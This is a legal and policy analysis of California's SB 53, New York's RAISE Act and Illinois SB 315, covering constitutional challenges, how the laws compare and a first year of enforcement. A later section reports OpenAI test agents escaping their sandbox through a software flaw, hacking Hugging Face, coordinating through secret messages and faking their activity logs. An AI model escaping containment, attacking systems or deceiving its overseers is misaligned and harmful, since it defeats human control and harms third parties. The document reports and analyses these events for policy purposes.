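The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Justice Gorsuch, with Justices Thomas and Barrett, thought judges cannot weigh a state's moral concern for pigs against farmers' costs. The other six accepted that courts can still balance burdens and benefits when a law does not discriminate. The challengers still lost, five votes to four, because two of those six joined Gorsuch and Thomas in finding that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Bullock reads *Ross* as generally limiting the doctrine to purposeful discrimination. That describes most likely outcomes well but slightly understates what is left, because a company can still bring a *Pike* claim, though it must first show a substantial burden.

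According to Bullock, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that laws such as the RAISE Act burden interstate commerce and are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replied that this is a policy disagreement, and Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such disagreements usually belong to "the people and their elected representatives".

A better precedent for the patchwork argument is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a trucker could not cross both states with the same mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule even though it was meant as a safety measure. In *Ross*, the Court treated such cases as concerning trucks, trains and other means of interstate transport. Even if a judge extended *Bibb* to AI, the challenger would need two states whose requirements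 conflict.

### Compelled disclosure and xAI's case against California

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company required to publish a report can therefore argue that the state is compelling its speech. The outcome usually depends on which standard of review the court applies.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate the content of speech. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees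 if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

The Court limited that standard in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which ruled against a California law requiring licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients about state-funded abortions. The standard did not apply because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

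California lost two more cases in 2024 before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court applied strict scrutiny to both laws because it thought they demanded opinions on contested subjects.

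xAI's other case will test how far those rulings extend to AI developers. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a summary may tell an illustrator which datasets Grok used and when they were collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets, and asked for an injunction while the case went on. A federal district judge refused.

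xAI appealed. In July 2026 California urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal because the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The phrase belongs to intermediate scrutiny, so the state was prepared to defend the law under a tougher standard than *Zauderer*. On 18 November xAI asked the appeals court to reverse the decision, and as of 28 November the court had not published a ruling. AB 2013 meanwhile stays in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so even a decision for xAI would not finally settle whether the law is valid.

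### How SB 53 would fare

Nobody is known to have sued over SB 53. One likely reason is that few companies have standing to sue, and some of those publicly supported the law. xAI has challenged laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota, but its known suits concern training data, discrimination and fake nude images. The Justice Department is known to have intervened only in the Colorado and Minnesota cases.

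A challenger would almost certainly lose a discrimination claim. SB 53 applies equally to Californian and out-of-state developers, and several of the companies it burdens most, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in California. A *Pike* claim would also be weak. Developers would struggle to show that the law burdens them substantially, because it mostly requires them to write down and follow precautions they choose themselves. California could show little evidence that the law prevents catastrophes, but under *Pike* the challenger has to prove that the burden clearly outweighs the benefit, and courts defer more to states on safety.

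Extraterritorial effect is a somewhat better argument, despite *Ross*. California's pork law applied to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model and covers the model's use inside the company as well as its release. If a developer trained a model in Tennessee and used it only there, California would still expect confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that internal use. In *Ross*, the Court left room to challenge laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A large developer that sells its other models to millions of Californians could hardly claim this, but one with no Californian customers or staff might. Even then, a court could exempt that developer without striking down the law for everyone else.

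The First Amendment is the most serious threat to SB 53. Some of the disclosures the law requires, such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, are plainly factual and would probably qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* standard. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are harder to defend, because a company has to state publicly how dangerous it thinks its model might be, and people disagree sharply about whether such dangers are real. These summaries resemble the reports on harm to children that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *NetChoice*.

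California would have some good answers to a First Amendment challenge. SB 53 lets each company choose its own method and reach its own conclusion, including that the risk is negligible. The reports in *NetChoice* were part of a scheme that pushed websites to restrict what children could see, whereas SB 53 concerns how a company tests and secures its own product. Preventing mass deaths is also as compelling an interest as a state can have. The state would still need to prove that publication helps prevent such deaths, and under strict scrutiny it would have to explain why confidential reports to officials, which would compel less speech, would not be enough.

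A successful First Amendment challenge wouldn't necessarily invalidate the whole law. The whistleblower protections don't compel companies to publish anything. Confidential incident reports look more like the ordinary reports that regulated businesses send to the government, though *NetChoice* shows that confidentiality alone doesn't exempt a report from the First Amendment. The provisions that let the public compare companies' precautions are most at risk.

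The AB 2013 appeal could therefore matter a great deal for SB 53, though a loss for California would affect it more than a win, because a list of data sources is closer to plain fact than an assessment of catastrophic risk. If the Ninth Circuit finds that California probably cannot require the list, SB 53's published risk summaries would be hard to defend. If the court sides with California, a challenger to SB 53 could still argue that risk assessments are matters of opinion. SB 53 is better protected against trade-secret complaints because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

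The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a federal law or FCC standard that required developers to publish the same risk assessments would face the same free-speech objection. If a court struck down that requirement in SB 53 on those grounds, its ruling would also limit what a federal replacement could require.

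## December 2025 to July 2026: New York and Illinois follow California

Within ten months of Newsom's signature, two more large states, New York and Illinois, had enacted laws built on the text of SB 53. New York cut down a much tougher bill of its own until it resembled California's, while Illinois started from California's text and added to it.

### How New York's bill came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had its final form. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the bill would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to report any "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the events that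 counted as safety incidents, including the theft or escape of a model's weights. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not need to have hurt anyone.

Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back. She agreed to sign the original text if lawmakers made her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*), and she signed it on 19 December 2025. In her signing memo, she called the changes "certain clarifications" (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*), but the amending bill repealed and replaced the entire article she had signed. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Wiley, *New York Finalizes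 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The new article takes its main definitions from SB 53 almost word for word. It replaces a threshold based on training costs with California's $500 million revenue test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* puts the old threshold at $100 million. The new article also drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes Hochul as saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

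New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs. The wording of the two states' safety framework requirements also differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks as identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. California's legislature had dropped wording similar to New York's after business groups objected. A company with a vague framework therefore runs a somewhat greater risk in New York.

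The new office can also write rules on implementation and add reporting and publication requirements without returning to the legislature. In September 2026, Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch would probably need a new statute, because the office's rulemaking power is limited to those subjects. By mid-November the office had opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

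### What Illinois added

Illinois lawmakers announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 as part of an eight-bill package, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, the newspaper group CNHI reported. The House passed it unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

Illinois combined California's definitions with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and fines, and added an annual audit, which no other state requires. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. To keep auditors independent, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend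 on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read these on its premises and may forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so a company that writes a weak framework and follows it faithfully should get a clean report. Illinois has therefore not fixed the largest weakness in SB 53. But the audit does help with enforcement, because a paid expert has to look for broken promises every year, whereas California's attorney general depends on tips and press reports. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes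 the change as a move from transparency to verification. The audit requirement may have come from New York. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act once contained a similar requirement, which negotiators removed under heavy industry influence.

The Illinois law protects whistleblowers less than SB 53 does. It bans retaliation in almost the same words but omits the provisions that let a punished employee sue and that shift the burden of proof to the company. Retaliation is also not among the violations for which the attorney general can seek a fine. A safety engineer fired for reporting a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

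### The three laws compared

The table draws on the texts of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
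| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
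| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize federal incident-reporting rules | General, including new reporting duties | No general power |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Yearly, with a fee |
| Whistleblowers | Retaliation banned; employees can sue | No provision | Retaliation banned; no right to sue under this law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
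| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial services office for registration | Attorney general; emergency management agency for registration |
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

### A theft discovered on 1 March 2027

New York and Illinois both copied California's condition that the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a large developer normally has no incident report to file under any of the three laws if nobody is hurt. The main exception is a theft in which the model itself took part by deceiving the developer's monitoring, which could count as an incident without any injury.

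Under the bill New York passed in June 2025, the company would probably have had to report the theft by 4 March, because the loss of a frontier model's weights is good evidence of increased risk. The current laws still prohibit it from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. California and New York could also fine it if the thief got in because the company had ignored the security practices in its own framework.

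Now suppose the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient died as a result, and the company learns of the theft and the death together that morning. It must then report to:

- the office in New York's Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on 4 March;
- the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois attorney general, by 9 a.m. on 4 March;
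- California's Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March.

If more people are in imminent danger, all three laws also require the company to notify an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March. One call to the FBI would probably satisfy all of them.

The company could use the same written report in every state, because the states all require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It would still have to send the report to four offices, and the simplest course would be to send all four copies by 4 March and not use the extra twelve days California allows. New York could complicate this by adding questions through rulemaking.

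If the thieves wait until July to use the model, the company does not have to report before then. Under the New York and Illinois laws, it must report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a reportable incident has happened, while California's law gives it 15 days from when it discovers one.

### The companies and the rival bills

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, but a few weeks earlier OpenAI had backed and Anthropic had opposed another Illinois bill, SB 3444. The proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection would have applied even if a model had helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Challenges OpenAI-Backed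 Illinois Bill to Limit AI Liability*, a company would have qualified only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI backed SB 3444 as a route to consistent state rules. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic had the better argument, because the bill would have given companies immunity in exchange for documents that SB 53 already required the largest of them to publish. SB 315 grants no such immunity and preserves duties under other laws, so a developer that passes its audit can still be sued for negligence. Another Illinois bill repeated some of SB 53's findings almost word for word.

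According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said of SB 315 that "clear expectations" about safety and accountability matter more as AI systems improve, and Anthropic said it was the first AI lab to support the bill. Google and Meta did not immediately answer questions from NBC News, according to an excerpt of its report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google as a partner, asked legislators to reject the bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, objected that companies would have to "expose sensitive systems" to outsiders.

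NetChoice (2026), another trade association, called the audit requirement "critically flawed" and complained that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". The law as passed does not contain the first phrase. It leaves "meaningful human oversight" undefined, but Illinois took that term from SB 53, so developers already have to work with it. Kovacevich's worry is more serious, because every outsider with access to a company's security documents adds to the risk of a leak. The restrictions on copying and note-taking reduce that risk but do not remove it.

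Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules but faced pressure from the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, as it had SB 53.

No fourth state had enacted a frontier-AI law by the end of November 2026. Anthropic had backed a Massachusetts bill that went further than Illinois's law. Pressure from the White House and the threat to broadband funding may have discouraged some states. Legislators may also have seen little point in a fourth similar law, since the same companies already had to follow the first three.

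### Common text or ratchet

Law firms have mostly described the three laws as converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will sell their models both in those states and everywhere else. DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws very similar apart from the audits. CNHI reported that Illinois lawmakers wanted such a standard and that industry lobbyists had urged them to set one. Lehane had asked for something similar when he called on states to mirror one another.

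The other reading is that each state adds a duty and the next state keeps it, as Anthropic's strategy of backing stronger and stronger bills would suggest. Illinois did keep New York's faster deadline, registration and higher fines for repeat violations. It also restored the ban on retaliation that New York lacked and added audits. By September 2026, a bill on independent risk assessments had reached Newsom's desk, so California might in turn follow the states that had followed it.

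The three states' definitions have converged while their procedures have become stricter. All three use the same computing threshold, revenue test and description of catastrophic risk. They also share the gap on stolen weights, even though New York's legislature had once voted for a bill without that gap. Illinois added audits, which it had no reason to do if the states simply wanted a common text. But the states have not only tightened the rules, since New York cut back its own bill and Illinois left out New York's rulemaking power.

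That pattern limits what a ratchet can achieve. A new procedure makes companies report faster or submit to more checks, but the definitions determine which companies and events it covers. If no state is willing to depart from California's definitions, states that follow California will copy any mistake in them.

### Three states legislating for fifty

A national company has to meet the strictest version of each requirement, a combination that neither Congress nor any state legislature has voted for. It will report within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, describe its precautions in the detail New York requires, and undergo Illinois's audits.

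One complaint about these laws is that a single state can become the national AI regulator. About 22% of Americans lived in California, New York and Illinois at the 2020 census, and Illinois alone had about 4%. A hospital in Montana or a programmer in Texas uses the same models but has no say in what those three legislatures decide. The problem is greatest with California's law, which is not expressly limited to developers based in the state, as Morrison Foerster noted in its April comparison with New York's. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, though that would exclude few commercial models.

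The usual reply, that Congress can act whenever it wishes, is legally correct but weaker as an argument about democratic consent. An ordinary bill has to pass both chambers, usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can therefore fail to act even when most Americans want a different rule.

A better reply is that these particular laws leave the most important decisions to the companies. If New York had kept its ban on unreasonably risky releases, one state's judgment could have kept a model from the whole country, because few developers would launch a national product without New York. None of the three laws as enacted lets officials block a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without registering, but this is weaker than licensing because neither statute lists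 any grounds for refusing a registration, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

State frontier-AI laws mostly give people in other states information they did not have before. A Texan, for example, can read an Illinois audit summary. Without these laws, a few unelected companies would decide how much to disclose. The objection that these laws affect people who did not elect the legislators who passed them would be much stronger if a state began to decide which models could be sold.

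### Keeping the copies aligned

Even laws closely copied from SB 53 can come to differ from it. If California raised its computing threshold after a yearly review of SB 53's definitions, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until their own legislatures acted. Copying has also produced small errors. Illinois exempts whistleblowers' reports from its public-records law but cites the wrong section of its own statute, and New York makes the same kind of mistake about the confidential summaries on internal use. Judges will probably read the provisions as the legislatures intended, but the uncertainty may make companies less frank in confidential reports.

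SB 53 treats a developer that follows an approved federal incident-reporting rule as following California's own. This approach, called deemed compliance, reduces duplication. New York copied the clause but also requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois could apply deemed compliance to its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. If a federal agency adopted a strict incident-reporting rule without audits, a developer could use it to meet the reporting requirements in California and New York but not in Illinois.

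A reciprocity clause would extend the same treatment to other states' laws, so a report filed in one state would count in another. None of the three laws has one. The clause would have to accept only rules at least as strict as the state's own, or companies would choose to comply with the weakest state's law. California could safely accept a report that met New York's 72-hour deadline, but New York could not accept one that met only California's 15-day deadline. SB 3444 contained a looser version, which would have let developers comply by adopting European Union safety requirements.

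States can also adopt a model act, a text drafted for all of them to enact. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business transactions, began as one. SB 53 has served as an informal model act, but no joint body maintains it or proposes the same amendment to every state at once. Each legislature could still change the text of a formal model act, whereas states that copy California's car standards under section 177 cannot change them.

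In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) writes that states could share reports without changing their statutes, and suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. New York is a sensible place to start because its law lets the new office send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion. California and Illinois list narrower sets of recipients, neither of which clearly includes another state's regulators, so most of the information would at first come from New York. A state without a frontier law could then learn about an incident without passing one, although developers would still have to file separately in California and Illinois.

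## 2026: what the first year of California's law shows about security

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and hacked another company, and California officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. By the end of November, the state had sued OpenAI over the attack under two older laws but had announced no penalty under SB 53.

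### What the companies published

Most large developers had safety frameworks before the law required them. According to the reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, publishing them was already an industry practice among major developers, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. About two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic introduced a framework written for SB 53 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

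OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and ties safeguards to the higher levels. For example, it calls for safeguards to keep a model that reaches "high" cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. An outsider can check whether OpenAI has declared a model "high" and then ask whether the safeguards are in place.

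xAI's framework gives outsiders much less to work with. Bullock called it "barebones" in July 2026 because it describes the company's precautions in cursory and general terms, even though Elon Musk often warns in public that superintelligent AI could end humanity. In Bullock's view xAI still complies with SB 53, and California has no realistic way to make it disclose as much as its competitors do.

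Attempts to score the companies' plans have not settled which developers are safest. The group Guidelight AI Standards compared five major labs' plans for containing a model that escapes control, and ranked OpenAI highest and Anthropic and Meta lowest. *OpenAI Backs California AI Safety Bill It Previously Opposed* (2026), by the digital-wallet company Cobo, reports this ranking secondhand, and the ranking doesn't measure the labs' actual security. Cobo reported it in August, a month after OpenAI's models had escaped. OpenAI may have earned part of its score with changes it made after the escape, but its first place does not prove that its containment worked.

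### The accusations against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came in its second month. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release would violate state law.

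OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in indirect tests or in the judgment of OpenAI's experts. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

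Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. Calvin had read the documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has acknowledged it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

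Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, the way it resolved the dispute is a problem for the law. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and justify the change. If it can instead call the old wording ambiguous and explain on release day what it meant, it can skip both steps and still say it followed its framework. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no matching excuse for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, and no court has had the chance. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

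In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check because it depends much less on how anyone reads the framework. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

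### The July escape

To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then worked their way through other computers on the company's research network to one that could connect to the internet. They inferred that the model-hosting platform Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions before it shut the intrusion down.

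Under SB 53, OpenAI had to report this only if it was a critical safety incident. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI went through the law's four categories of such incidents in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three don't apply because they require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only under certain conditions.

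One is that the model deceived its developer, which has become much easier to argue since Arnold and Llerena wrote. At that time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

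The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED read this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably qualified, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to see whether models would attack a real company. Their reading is better because the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

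The hardest condition to meet is that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and cost little, and Arnold and Llerena considered it far from an event that kills dozens of people. A lawyer for the state could answer that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without supervision or evading its developer's control, and that these agents did both. But the state would still have to connect their conduct to a foreseeable risk of harm on the scale the law sets.

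California did not try. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings on the faked logs, but the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

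The public therefore learned about the attack in other ways.

| When (2026) | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The attacker was a group of agents running on OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| August | The models had coordinated through message boards | OpenAI staff at a security conference |
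| Late August | About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research |
| September | OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | California's attorney general |

METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI set the terms. Their investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have had to accept those limits.

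A mandatory report would not have filled the gap, because it would have gone to the state in confidence and needed little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge the danger, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. They propose that developers report stolen models and losses of control even when nobody is hurt, with a brief notice first and a fuller account after the emergency. They also want officials to have the power to investigate.

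OpenAI also asked for changes in August, urging California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought they might be necessary.

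### What the state has received

The Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports and internal-use summaries through an online portal but has not published how many it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

She is uncertain partly because the law keeps incident reports confidential and does not require the office to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the office has received ten reports or none. The first summary may not help much, because there are about a dozen frontier developers and officials will struggle to describe an incident in any detail without revealing which developer it involved.

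The summaries on internal use were the state's best chance of an early warning about OpenAI's tests. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI's summary mentioned the irregular activity in May. Arnold and Llerena point out that this kind of rule gives a company a reason to do fewer risk assessments, or to do them less carefully, if it has to report only the ones it carries out and no law sets a minimum for them.

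The public does not yet know whether anyone has used SB 53's whistleblower protections, because the attorney general's anonymized yearly summaries of employees' reports do not begin until 2027. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety in September, Mission Local reported. But people who sign a letter or quit do not need a protected channel, and the letter is poor evidence about whether an engineer who sees a specific violation would risk reporting it. After the July attack, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure that it did not retaliate against employees who came forward, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition also told OpenAI to stop the tests that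 had led to the attack until it could show they were safe.

### Suing under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, and his office said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He announced a lawsuit on 16 November.

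The first page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Those last two allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still matter in the case.

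Bonta had a practical reason to use the older laws. OpenAI could easily pay the fines in SB 53, but under unfair competition and nuisance law he can ask a judge to order the company to change how it tests models. No court has ruled on his allegations.

During the investigation, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which SB 53's routine disclosures had not made public. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had supplied "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages about selected incidents. If he is right, a state office that relies on a company's own short report will learn even less.

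### New information, changed practice and lower risk

SB 53 has probably produced some new information, but much of it is confidential. If large developers are complying, they now regularly tell the state about the risks from their unreleased models, which they did not have to do before. The public has gained less, because the best-known companies were already publishing frameworks, but the law gave those frameworks legal force. In 2024 the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. In 2026 OpenAI had to defend its compliance with the law, saying it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

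SB 53 was likely to make the most difference to developers that would otherwise have published little. xAI's framework suggests that the law can get a reluctant company to publish something, but not much more.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a dozen co-writers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and strengthen independent evaluation. Several of the writers have first-hand knowledge of the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

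The evidence that SB 53 changed what companies do is weaker. OpenAI did change its practice in August, when it found that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. It said that securing its tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Hugging Face attack is the obvious explanation for the change. SB 53 may have contributed, since a company that ignores the thresholds in its framework now breaks the law, but OpenAI had strong reasons to act without it.

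However, KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that SB 53 would make it harder for companies to retreat from their safety programs. The law does require companies to disclose such changes publicly, but it did not keep these pledges in place.

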